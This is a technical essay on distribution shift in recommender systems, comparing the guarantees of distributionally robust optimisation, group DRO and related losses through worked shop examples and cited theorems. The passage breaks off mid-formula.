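# Distributionally Robust Optimisation, Invariant Risk Minimisation and Domain Adaptation for Recommenders: What Is Proved and What Holds in Use

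## Recommenders, distribution shift and what a guarantee says

A recommender system is software that selects items for a particular user, such as products in a shop, films on a streaming service or posts in a feed. Engineers usually fit a model to a log of what people clicked, bought or rated, then apply it to later behaviour. That behaviour differs from the log because tastes and stock change, and because the recommender's own choices affect what people see and do next. Researchers call this second effect performative shift. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution that produced the training data and the one the model is used on. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and domain adaptation all have theorems that bound how much quality a model can lose to such a shift. The three frameworks make different assumptions about the future,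 and their guarantees apply to a real system only where those assumptions hold.

### Learning from a log

An example shop has four customers and five items. Ana and Ben camp, and Chloe and Dev read. The log holds ten records, each listing a customer, an item the shop displayed to that customer, and the response. A response of 1 means a purchase and 0 means none. A dash means the shop never displayed that item to that customer.

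| | Tent | Stove | Novel | Atlas | Kettle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | – | – | – |
| Chloe | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | – |
| Dev | – | – | 1 | 1 | – |

A conventional recommender fits a function $f$ that takes a user and an item and predicts the response. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Recommender System*, write the training goal as the sum of the errors between predicted and recorded responses over all records in the log. Their survey uses "robust" to mean resistant to fake users and accidental clicks, so calling a recommender robust does not guarantee that it handles distribution shift. Matrix factorisation, a classic model, gives every user and every item a short list of numbers and combines a user's list with an item's list into a score. Ana and Ben bought the same things, so fitting gives them similar numbers, and Ana's refusal of the novel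 lowers Ben's score for it even though he never saw it.

Choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the training data is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, define the two quantities involved. Write $x$ for the input (here a user and an item), $y$ for the outcome, $\ell$ for the loss on one case and $P$ for the distribution that produced the log. The risk is the expected loss under $P$, and the empirical risk is the average over the $n$ records at hand:

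$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big],\qquad \hat R_P(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

Nobody can compute the risk, because nobody knows $P$. ERM minimises the average instead, and its guarantee concerns the gap between the two. For one model fixed in advance, with a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a gap of $\varepsilon$ or more to $2\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2)$. Training, however, picks the model after looking at the data, and that can ruin the estimate. von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of a classifier that memorises every training label and answers "1" everywhere else: its training error is zero, and on new cases it does no better than a coin toss. The usual repair is to demand a small gap for all candidate models at once. With $m$ candidates the failure probability grows at most $m$-fold. In the form that *From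 Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives for a finite set of models, the result is that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate satisfies

$$R_P(f)\le \hat R_P(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 candidates, 95% confidence and 10,000 independent records, the square root comes to 0.023. With the shop's ten records it comes to 0.73.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, calls this a "what-you-see-is-what-you-get" guarantee. The proof assumes that the records are drawn independently from $P$ and that future data come from the same $P$. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf list among the standard assumptions that the distribution does not change over time. If the model is used on data from another distribution $Q$, the relevant risk is $R_Q(f)$, which the inequality does not connect to the log. Adding records to the log only improves the estimate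 of $R_P(f)$.

The difference can be large. In the shop example, suppose campers never want books and readers never want camping gear, and consider a crude model that predicts every customer buys whatever the shop displays. The model is wrong on two of the ten logged records, an average loss of 0.2, but on eight of the sixteen pairs of a customer with one of the first four items, an average loss of 0.5. The loss is lower on the log because the shop mostly displayed items to people who wanted them.

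*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) treats this as a problem of exposure, meaning which items a user had the chance to respond to. Its correction divides the loss on each record by its propensity, the probability that the record entered the log. If the shop was certain to display matching pairs and had a one-in-four chance of displaying each mismatched one, each of the two errors counts four times, and eight errors over sixteen pairs give the correct value of 0.5. Schnabel and colleagues also compared two predictors on film ratings that they had completed artificially, so that the true errors were known. One predictor turned some one-star ratings into fives, and the other turned the same number of four-star ratings into fives. Their true mean errors were 0.102 and 0.026, but the plain average over the roughly 5% of ratings in the simulated log gave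 0.011 and 0.173, which ranked the worse predictor first. The weighted estimate recovered both true values.

The correction works only if every pair has a propensity above zero, and the kettle's pairs have a propensity of zero. The crude model's loss over all twenty pairs is 0.4 if everyone would buy a kettle and 0.6 if nobody would. We cannot tell which is correct by reweighting these ten records. A distribution's support is the set of cases to which it gives non-zero probability, and the kettle is outside the log's support.

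### Recommenders built from language models

A large language model can help a conventional recommender, for instance by turning item descriptions into features, or it can do the recommending itself. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction and names ByteDance's HLLM, Kuaishou's OneRec and Amazon's Rufus as industrial systems that use language models. Below, "language-model recommender" means a system in which the language model ranks or generates the items.

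Such a system writes the user's history as text. *Does LLM Focus on the Right Words?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt with two parts, a task description and the titles of past purchases. For Ana it might read "Predict this customer's next purchase. Bought so far: tent." The model then produces an item's title one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that pick from a list of candidates in the prompt from models that generate an item freely. Its experiments match the generated text to real items and rank the whole catalogue.

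A general-purpose language model has not seen the shop's log. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it further to output the item each user chose next, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ell_j(\theta),\qquad \ell_j(\theta)=-\sum_{k=1}^{T_j}\log P_\theta\big(s_{j,k}\mid x_j,\,s_{j,1},\dots,s_{j,k-1}\big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $\ell_j$ is the loss on the $j$-th example and $x_j$ is its prompt. The title of the item the user chose next has $T_j$ tokens, and $s_{j,k}$ is the $k$-th of them. The model's adjustable weights are $\theta$, and $P_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to a token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. If the stove's title has two tokens and the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the example contributes $-\ln 0.5 - \ln 0.8 \approx 0.92$. Because the loss is an average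 over the logged examples, SFT is a case of ERM and depends on $P$ in the same way.

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, object that SFT uses only the chosen items, while a recommender has to rank the chosen above the rest. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers first used to fit chat models to human judgements, trains on pairs:

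$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The prompt is $x$, the preferred item is $y_w$ and the rejected item is $y_l$. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a whole title, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen reference copy, normally the model after SFT. $\beta$ controls how closely the trained model stays to that reference. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the preference data. At the start, the model equals its reference, so both fractions are 1 and the loss is $-\ln 0.5=0.69$. Suppose training doubles the probability of the stove for Ana and halves that of the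 novel. With $\beta=1$, the expression inside $\sigma$ becomes $\ln 4$, $\sigma$ returns 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.22.

The source of the rejected items matters a great deal. Chen and colleagues draw them at random from the items the user did not choose. In the shop, this could pair Chloe's novel with the kettle and train the model to treat the kettle as rejected, even though Chloe never saw it. Conventional recommenders have long had the same problem. Chen and colleagues show that DPO has the structure of Bayesian personalised ranking, an older loss that raises the score of a chosen item above that of an unchosen one.

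### Which part of the distribution moves

A shift can change the inputs (covariate shift), the outcomes given the inputs (concept shift), or the support. The table applies these three categories to a model that scores user-item pairs.

| Shift | In the shop | Inputs | Outcomes given inputs | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item popularity | A film about explorers sends shoppers to the atlas | Change | Change if the same customer now wants it more | Same |
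| Time and season | The log covers summer and winter arrives | Change | Change, unless the date is an input | Changes if the date is an input |
| Exposure | The shop starts to display books to campers | Change | Same | Changes for pairs it never displayed before |
| New items | A sleeping bag enters stock | Change | Same for old items, unknown for the new one | Changes |
| Changed preferences | Ana gives up camping | Same at first | Change | Same |

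For the row on seasons, adding the date to the inputs does not account for how outcomes vary over the year if the log contains only summer dates, because every winter case then falls outside the support.

For a language-model recommender, the input is a purchase history and the outcome is the next item, so the classification differs. When the atlas becomes fashionable, the same history leads to a different next purchase, so a change in popularity is a change in outcomes given inputs. A change in exposure is too, since customers seldom buy what the shop does not display. A theorem that allows only the distribution of inputs to change might therefore cover a popularity shift for a pair-scoring model but not for a language model.

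Real events rarely cause only one kind of shift. In their survey, Wang and colleagues attribute shift to changing preferences, item popularity and external events. Zhao and colleagues give the example of the COVID-19 lockdowns, when demand for medical, fitness and entertainment products rose together. A model trained on data from those months could learn a link between fitness equipment and medical supplies that does not reflect users' lasting tastes. The way experimenters split a dataset can hide or expose such effects. *Talos* (2026) uses both a random split, which gives training and test data the same distribution, and a split by time, with the earliest 80% of interactions for training and the latest 20% for testing.

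### Scoring a ranking

Two measures recur in these experiments. HR@K (hit rate) is 1 if the right item is among the top K and 0 otherwise. NDCG@K (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also depends on the item's position. With a single right item at rank $r$, the score is $1/\log_2(1+r)$ if $r\le K$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose Ana's next purchase is the stove and the system ranks the items tent, atlas, stove, novel, kettle. HR@1 is 0, HR@3 is 1 and NDCG@3 is $1/\log_2 4=0.5$. NDCG@3 would have been 0.63 with the stove in second place and 1 with it in first. With several right items, NDCG adds up their discounted scores and divides by the total for the best possible order. Experimenters average both measures over users.

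Large catalogues lower recommenders' scores. Zhao and colleagues report that, under a popularity shift on the Yelp2018 dataset, their method reached an HR@10 of 1.53% and the best competitor reached 1.02%.

### The form of a guarantee

Most theorems about shift extend the ERM inequality by one term:

$$R_Q(f)\;\le\;\underbrace{\hat R_P(f)}_{\text{measured risk}}\;+\;\underbrace{D(P,Q)}_{\text{shift}}\;+\;\underbrace{\varepsilon(n,\delta)}_{\text{finite data}}.$$

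For a loss between 0 and 1, the simplest choice of $D$ is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to the same event. Let $P$ be uniform over the shop's ten logged pairs and $Q$ uniform over all twenty. The pairs outside the log together have probability 0 under $P$ and 0.5 under $Q$, so the distance is 0.5. Treating the log as the whole of $P$ removes the finite-data term, so the bound for the crude model is $0.2+0.5=0.7$. Whatever customers think of the kettle, the true loss lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

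Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove a finer version, with separate terms for inputs and outcomes:

$$R_Q(f)\le R_P(f)+L_f L'_\ell\, S_{\text{cov}}+L_\ell\, S_{\text{cpt}}.$$

$S_{\text{cov}}$ measures how far the training inputs must move to match the inputs in use, with a small penalty that makes the optimal plan for moving them unique. $S_{\text{cpt}}$ is the average difference in outcomes between the cases which that plan pairs up. $L_f$ limits how fast the model's prediction can change as its input changes; $L_\ell$ and $L'_\ell$ do the same for the loss as the true outcome and the prediction change, respectively. Earlier bounds compared outcomes at the same input under both distributions, but the log has no outcomes for the kettle. Theorists often assume that this problem does not arise. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying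 Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) lists positivity in causal inference and support overlap in importance sampling among such assumptions, and the non-zero propensities of Schnabel and colleagues are an example. Chen and Xia instead compare the kettle with nearby items in the log. But their estimate of $S_{\text{cpt}}$ needs outcomes from both distributions, and a shop has no outcomes from use before launch.

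Each framework needs a substitute for that knowledge. DRO needs an ambiguity set (a set of distributions around that of the logged data) that contains the future distribution. IRM needs data from several environments, such as seasons or regions, to identify an invariant predictor, one whose features relate to the outcome in the same way in every environment. Domain adaptation needs unlabelled data from the domain where the recommender will be used, to estimate a divergence between that domain and the training domain.

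A true bound is still useless if it is no lower than the largest possible loss, as with an error rate of "at most 150%". Such a bound is called vacuous. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) computed bounds for prompts that ask a language model to detect hate speech, with no distribution shift. A handwritten prompt had a test error of 0.145 and a bound of 1.977. A prompt optimised for the bound itself had a test error of 0.112 and a bound of 0.468. Part of that improvement came from testing the better prompt on more examples; recalculated for 160 examples, the handwritten prompt's bound drops to 0.818. The rest comes from how the finite-data term penalises the candidates. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) describes a version of this term that uses each model's prior probability, fixed before seeing the data, instead of the number of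 models, so a candidate that was likely from the outset receives a smaller penalty.

The SFT loss has no upper limit, because the negative logarithm of a probability grows without bound as the probability approaches zero. Bounds for language models are therefore compared with the loss from random guessing. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) puts that baseline at 18.0 bits for Gemma-2B and reports a bound of 13.6 bits, which is not vacuous but still allows a high loss.

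Hit rates leave almost no room for an informative bound. If the loss is $1-\text{HR@10}$, a hit rate of 1.53% gives a loss of about 0.985, and any bound that adds more than about 0.015 is vacuous because the loss cannot exceed 1. With 1,000 candidate models and 95% confidence, it takes about 23,000 independent records to bring the finite-data term below that margin, and the shift term must fit within what remains.

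## What distributionally robust optimisation proves

DRO needs no estimate of the shift term. The designer chooses the ambiguity set $\mathcal{U}(P)$, and training looks for the model with the lowest risk under the worst distribution in it:

$$\min_f\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}(P)} R_Q(f).$$

If the future distribution $Q^*$ lies in the set, the model's risk in use cannot exceed the worst-case risk:

$$Q^*\in\mathcal{U}(P)\ \Rightarrow\ R_{Q^*}(f)\le\max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}(P)}R_Q(f).$$

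This bound follows from the definition of a maximum, so it holds for any model, including one trained by ERM. Zhou and Liu (2026) point out in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning* that robust training yields the model with the smallest bound. The hard part is choosing a set that contains the future distribution but is small enough to give a useful bound.

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. The set of all distributions with a given mean and variance includes implausible ones, because very different distributions can share both. Most later work starts from a nominal distribution, usually that of the logged data, and includes every distribution within a chosen radius of it. The distance measure then determines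 which shifts the set covers.

### Sets that reweight the log

The most common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write $z$ for a case, meaning an input together with its outcome:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_z Q(z)\ln\frac{Q(z)}{P(z)}.$$

It is zero when $Q=P$ and grows as $Q$ gives more weight to cases that are rare under $P$. A KL set of radius $\rho$ contains every $Q$ with a divergence of at most $\rho$. Searching through all of them sounds impossible, but the problem has a dual form, an equivalent problem with a single unknown $\tau$, called the temperature:

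$$\max_{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\rho}R_Q(f)=\min_{\tau>0}\Big\{\tau\rho+\tau\ln\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell/\tau}\big]\Big\}.$$

The worst distribution multiplies the probability of each case by a factor proportional to $e^{\ell/\tau}$, where $\ell$ is the model's loss on that case and $\tau$ is the temperature. When $\tau$ is low, nearly all the weight goes to the cases with the highest losses.

Suppose mainstream users make up 90% of a log and each has a loss of 0.2, while niche users make up 10% and each has a loss of 0.6. The average risk is $0.9\times0.2+0.1\times0.6=0.24$. If niche users rise to 30%, the divergence from the log is $0.7\ln(0.7/0.9)+0.3\ln(0.3/0.1)\approx0.154$, so a set of that radius just includes the change. The worst-case risk over that set is $0.7\times0.2+0.3\times0.6=0.32$. The ratio of niche to mainstream users rises from 1/9 to 3/7, a factor of 3.86, so by the weighting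 rule $e^{(0.6-0.2)/\tau}=3.86$, which gives a temperature of $\tau\approx0.30$. The two terms of the dual are then 0.046 and 0.274, which also add up to 0.32.

| Niche share in use | KL radius needed | Matching temperature | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | – | 0.24 |
| 30% | 0.154 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.511 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 2.303 | approaches 0 | 0.60 |

If niche users reach 50%, the risk is 0.40, which is above the guaranteed 0.32. The theorem is still true, because the new distribution lies 0.511 from the log, so it is outside the set the theorem covers. But an operator who knows only the 0.32 figure can't tell from it that the guarantee no longer applies.

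KL belongs to a larger family, the φ-divergences (some authors write f-divergences), which average a convex function of the ratio $Q(z)/P(z)$. Zhou and Liu work with the Cressie–Read divergences, a subfamily with an index $k>1$ and the dual

$$\min_{\eta}\Big\{c_k\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^{k_*}\big]^{1/k_*}+\eta\Big\},\qquad c_k=\big(1+k(k-1)\rho\big)^{1/k},\quad k_*=\frac{k}{k-1}.$$

Here $(\ell-\eta)_+$ is the amount by which a loss exceeds the threshold $\eta$, or zero if it does not. Cases below the threshold get no weight, and the others are reweighted by a factor proportional to $(\ell-\eta)^{k_*-1}$. For $k=2$ this factor rises linearly with the loss, and the worst-case risk is at most the mean loss plus $\sqrt{2\rho}$ times the standard deviation of the losses. In the example the standard deviation is 0.12, so a radius of 0.222 gives $0.24+0.08=0.32$. Conditional value at risk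 (CVaR), the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of cases with the highest losses, is a limiting case of the family. It allows each case's probability to rise to at most $1/\alpha$ times its original value. With $\alpha=1/3$, the share of niche users can triple to 30%, and the result is again 0.32. The values 0.154, 0.222 and 1/3 therefore all describe the same change in the user base, so a radius is hard to interpret without knowing which divergence it belongs to.

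All these sets only reweight cases that $P$ already contains. If $Q$ gives any probability to the kettle, which the example shop never displayed, the ratio $Q/P$ divides by zero and the divergence is infinite, so $Q$ stays outside the set however large its finite radius. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, state this as a general limit of information-theoretic sets.

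In practice the restriction is tighter still, because software centres the set on the recorded log rather than the unknown $P$. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) observe in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that every member of such a set is a distribution over the training records. The set therefore excludes an existing customer's first purchase of an existing item, which is the kind of purchase recommenders exist to produce.

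Reversing the divergence gives a set defined by $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)\le0.154$, in which $Q$ can move up to 14% of its probability to cases that the log lacks, including kettles. But the log holds no responses to the kettle, so the maximum is computed using whichever response gives the higher loss.

### Known groups

Group DRO replaces the radius with a list of groups. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019) minimise the loss of the worst group, $\max_k R_{P_k}(f)$, where $P_k$ is the distribution within group $k$. A weighted average of the group losses cannot exceed the largest of them, so the worst-group loss is an upper bound for every mix of the groups. In the two-group example, this bound is 0.6 and holds at 30%, 50% and 100%.

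During training, each group has a weight $g_k$. After each step, the algorithm multiplies that weight by $e^{\nu\hat R_k}$, where $\hat R_k$ is the group's current average loss and $\nu$ is a step size, and then rescales the weights to add up to one. Starting from equal weights with $\nu=1$, the niche users' weight rises from 0.50 to 0.60 in one step. It keeps rising until their average loss is no higher than the other users'. Zhai and colleagues cite a proof that in convex problems, where every local minimum is a global one, the error of this procedure shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ steps.

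The guarantee holds only if the right groups are known in advance and the cases within each group stay as they were. If niche users change their tastes, or a third kind of user arrives, 0.6 is no longer a guaranteed bound.

In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) combine the two ideas by letting only the group shares change, and only within a KL radius. The weights are then proportional to $e^{\hat R_k/\tau}$, as in the two-group example. That example gives every user in a group the same loss. Where losses differ within groups, a KL set over individual records can also put more weight on the worst-served people in each group, so its worst case at the same radius would be above 0.32.

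### Sets that move cases

The Wasserstein distance $W(P,Q)$ measures how far one must move probability, on average, to turn $P$ into $Q$. It requires a distance $d(z,z')$ between cases, and in return it can reach cases that the log lacks. Birrell and Shen give the dual for general transport costs. With a distance as the cost it reads

$$\max_{W(P,Q)\le r}R_Q(f)=\min_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda r+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\Big[\max_{z'}\big\{\ell(z')-\lambda\,d(z,z')\big\}\Big]\Big\}.$$

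The worst distribution keeps each case's weight but replaces the case with a nearby one if this increases the loss by more than $\lambda$ times the distance between them.

Suppose 20% of the shop's records concern the stove, with a loss of 0.1, and the model's loss on the kettle would be 0.9. Suppose also that the only possible change is to replace stove records with kettle records. If the designer puts the two items at distance 0.2, because both belong in a camp kitchen, a radius of 0.02 allows 10% of all records to change, and the worst-case risk rises by 0.08. If the designer puts them at distance 1, because they are in different departments, the same radius allows only 2% to change, and the risk rises by 0.016. The log is the same in both cases, so the guarantee depends on the designer's judgement about which items are similar. For a new item, the shop has no purchases to check that judgement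 against.

A Wasserstein set also places a single limit on the total shift in the distribution across the whole catalogue, so the worst case may concentrate all of that shift in one small part. According to *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Papagoudis and Boskos, 2026), such sets can include distributions that are very unlikely to have produced the data. Papagoudis and Boskos divide the space into regions and give each its own limit, so a shop with steady book sales and erratic camping sales could protect mainly against shifts in camping sales. They set the limits by simulation and leave a finite-sample guarantee to later work.

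Birrell and Shen's own refinement is a set that permits both moving and reweighting cases. Their theorems put an infinite cost on changing a case's outcome, which suits their purpose of protecting against manipulated inputs. For a shop, if cases can be moved but not reweighted, the overall share of purchases stays exactly as it was in the log, so the set excludes a general fall in demand at any radius.

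### From the log to the distribution behind it

So far $P$ has stood for the true distribution behind the log. Zhou and Liu prove what happens when training uses $n$ records instead. They assume independent records from $P$, a bounded space of cases and losses between 0 and $M$. Let $\hat f$ be the model with the lowest worst-case loss on the log, and let $R_k(P,f)$ be the worst-case risk over a Cressie–Read set around $P$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

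$$R_k(P,\hat f)\le\min_f R_k(P,f)+2c_k\,\mathfrak{R}_n^{1/k_*}+\frac{3c_k^2M}{c_k-1}\left(\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}\right)^{1/(2k_*)}.$$

The quantity $\mathfrak{R}_n$ is a Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the candidate models' losses, cut off at a threshold and raised to the power $k_*$, can match random signs. The earlier theory in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) uses the number of functions needed to approximate all the candidates' losses. Zhou and Liu replace that number with $\mathfrak{R}_n$ because it is infinite for some very simple classifiers, such as those that output "yes" inside an interval.

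The theorem is sound, but its bound is weak at realistic sample sizes. With $k=2$, the radius of 0.222 from the example, losses of at most 1, 95% confidence and 10,000 records, the last term alone is 2.5, so the bound is vacuous. Reducing that term to 1 takes about 390,000 records, and reducing it to 0.1 takes nearly four billion, because at $k=2$ it shrinks only with the fourth root of $n$. The term also grows without limit as the radius goes to zero, even though the problem then becomes plain ERM, which has a far better bound, so much of the looseness must come from the proof.

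The rate is better for Wasserstein and related sets. Birrell and Shen show that the lowest worst-case risk computed from the log exceeds or falls short of its true counterpart by more than $2D_n+\varepsilon$ with probability at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2/M^2}$ in each direction, where $D_n$ again measures the complexity of the candidates. With 10,000 records and $M=1$, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.012 gives about 95% confidence in each direction. Their conditions include a limit on how fast the loss can change with the input. All of these results concern only the error from having a finite log, and do not show that the future distribution lies in the set.

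### The softmax loss as a robust loss

Many recommenders already train on a loss with a robust reading. For a user $u$, call the items the user chose positives and a sample of the rest negatives, with distributions $P_u^+$ and $P_u^-$. Let $f(u,i)$ be the model's score for item $i$. The softmax loss pushes up the positives' share of the total exponentiated score. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *BSL*, leave the positive item out of the denominator, where it matters little among many negatives. Up to scaling and a constant, the loss is then

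$$-\mathbb{E}_{i\sim P_u^+}[f(u,i)]+\tau\ln\mathbb{E}_{j\sim P_u^-}\big[e^{f(u,j)/\tau}\big].$$

To derive the equivalence, start from a plainer aim: high scores for positives and low scores for negatives, with the negatives drawn from the worst distribution $Q$ within a KL radius $\eta$ of $P_u^-$. That means minimising

$$-\mathbb{E}_{i\sim P_u^+}[f(u,i)]+\max_{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_u^-)\le\eta}\mathbb{E}_{j\sim Q}[f(u,j)].$$

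Replacing the constraint with a penalty of $\tau$ per unit of divergence gives the objective $\mathbb{E}_Q[f]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_u^-)$. The $Q$ that maximises it is proportional to $P_u^-(j)\,e^{f(u,j)/\tau}$, and the maximum is $\tau\ln\mathbb{E}_{P_u^-}[e^{f/\tau}]$. Adding back the allowance $\tau\eta$ and minimising over $\tau$ gives the KL dual, with scores in place of losses. If the engineer fixes $\tau$ and treats $\tau\eta$ as a constant, the softmax loss remains. The temperature $\tau$, which engineers tune by trial and error, therefore controls a robustness radius.

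Suppose Ana's sampled negatives are the kettle, the novel and the atlas, in equal shares, and the model scores them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.2, the kettle gets 79% of the weight and the implied radius is 0.43. At a temperature of 1, the kettle gets 43% and the radius is 0.02. Even at a fixed temperature, the radius differs between users and changes as training spreads the scores out. Wu and colleagues approximate the temperature as $\tau\approx\sqrt{V/(2\eta)}$, where $V$ is the variance of the negatives' scores. This approximation is rough at moderate radii. With the losses of the two-group example, it gives 0.22, while the exact value is 0.30.

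Wu and colleagues argue that this robustness explains why the softmax loss copes with false negatives, which are items that a user would like but never chose. Their explanation requires the true distribution of negatives to lie in the set. *Correct and Weight* (2026) accepts the link with DRO but warns that false negatives can come to dominate training. The weighting rule supports this warning, because it gives the most weight to the kettle, which the model expects Ana to like. She may well like it, and her not choosing it is no sign of dislike, because she has never seen it. At a low temperature, training then pushes its score down hardest.

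The equivalence guarantees very little about future users. The set varies only the negatives of a user who is already in the log. The distribution of positives and the mix of users stay fixed, so the guarantee doesn't cover a rise in niche users or a change in Ana's tastes. A method can therefore be "equivalent to DRO" over negatives and still be plain ERM over users. The guarantee also bounds a difference in scores, not a hit rate or a number of sales. *To Cool or not to Cool?* (2024) derives the same kind of loss for language models, with candidate tokens in place of items, and lets the temperature vary from token to token. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning uses nearly the same formula with the temperature fixed at 1.

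### When robust and ordinary training coincide

Hu and colleagues prove that when the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, DRO over a φ-divergence set ranks models in the same order as average risk, as long as the worst-case risk is below 1. Reweighting can only raise the risk by shifting probability from right answers to wrong ones, so the worst-case risk depends only on the error rate. For CVaR, *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) shows that the worst-case error is the ordinary error divided by $\alpha$, capped at 1. With $\alpha=1/3$, error rates of 10% and 12% become 30% and 36%, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

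When each test case has one right item, one minus the hit rate is a loss of this kind. Choosing a recommender by its worst-case hit rate over a KL set of test cases therefore returns the one with the best average hit rate. The bound also becomes uninformative at a small radius. At Zhao and colleagues' hit rate of 1.53%, a distribution made up entirely of misses has a KL divergence of only 0.0154 from the test data, a tenth of the radius in the two-group example. Any KL radius above 0.0154 therefore gives a worst-case loss of 1.

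Hu and colleagues extend the result to the smoother losses used to train models, such as cross-entropy. With unlimited data and no restriction on the model, robust training on such a loss also has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. To avoid this, they make examples in the same group share a weight. They compared the methods on eight datasets where the class proportions could shift within a KL radius of 0.5. On the "adult" dataset, ordinary training had an average error of 15.3% and a worst-case error of 30.4%. DRO without groups scored 15.4% and 30.4%, while the grouped version had a higher average error of 18.7% but a much lower worst-case error of 19.1%. On "satimage", however, the grouped version raised the average error from 25.2% to 32.2% and left the worst-case error almost unchanged, at 39.6% against 39.5%.

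The 2021 paper by Zhai and colleagues offers another solution, which is to choose one of several models at random for each case. If five models are each right 90% of the time and no two are wrong on the same case, the worst-served tenth of cases has an expected error of 0.2, compared with 1 for a single model.

A separate problem affects models with more parameters than training records. Such a model can fit every record perfectly, at which point the average loss and the worst-group loss are both zero and the group weights have no further effect. Zhai and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for a linear model with squared loss and linearly independent inputs, every weighting scheme that drives the training error to zero reaches the same parameters as ERM. Each training step adds a weighted combination of the input vectors, so the parameters can only move within the space those vectors span, and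 exactly one point in that space fits all the records. In a test on six images of handwritten digits (five zeros and a one), ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. The theorem extends to very wide neural networks, and *Contextures* (2025) restates the conclusion that reweighting cannot improve on ERM in this setting.

Sagawa and Hashimoto had seen the failure in practice, and found that group DRO works when the model is kept from fitting the training data perfectly. With early stopping or an unusually strong penalty on large parameters, accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks. Zhai and colleagues show theoretically that a penalty helps only if it is strong enough to lower training performance noticeably. The theorem may not fully apply to recommenders. Two customers whose histories contain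 only the same tent can buy different things next, and no model can assign both purchases a probability of 1. Their inputs are also identical, which violates the assumption of linear independence.

### Choosing the radius

Much of the theory lets the radius shrink as data accumulate. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) remark in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* that this makes DRO a protection against overfitting, not against substantial shifts. Even for that purpose, the standard radius for a Wasserstein set shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$ with $n$ records in $d>2$ dimensions. If each record consists of 64 numbers, halving the radius takes $2^{64}$ times as many records.

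Li and colleagues then keep the radius fixed and bound the loss under the actual future distribution $Q^*$. They assume a bounded space of cases, a bounded loss and a limit $L$ on how fast the loss changes between cases. With high probability,

$$R_{Q^*}(\hat f)-\min_f R_{Q^*}(f)\le L\max\big(0,\,W(P,Q^*)-r\big)+\Lambda_r+\Delta+\varepsilon_n.$$

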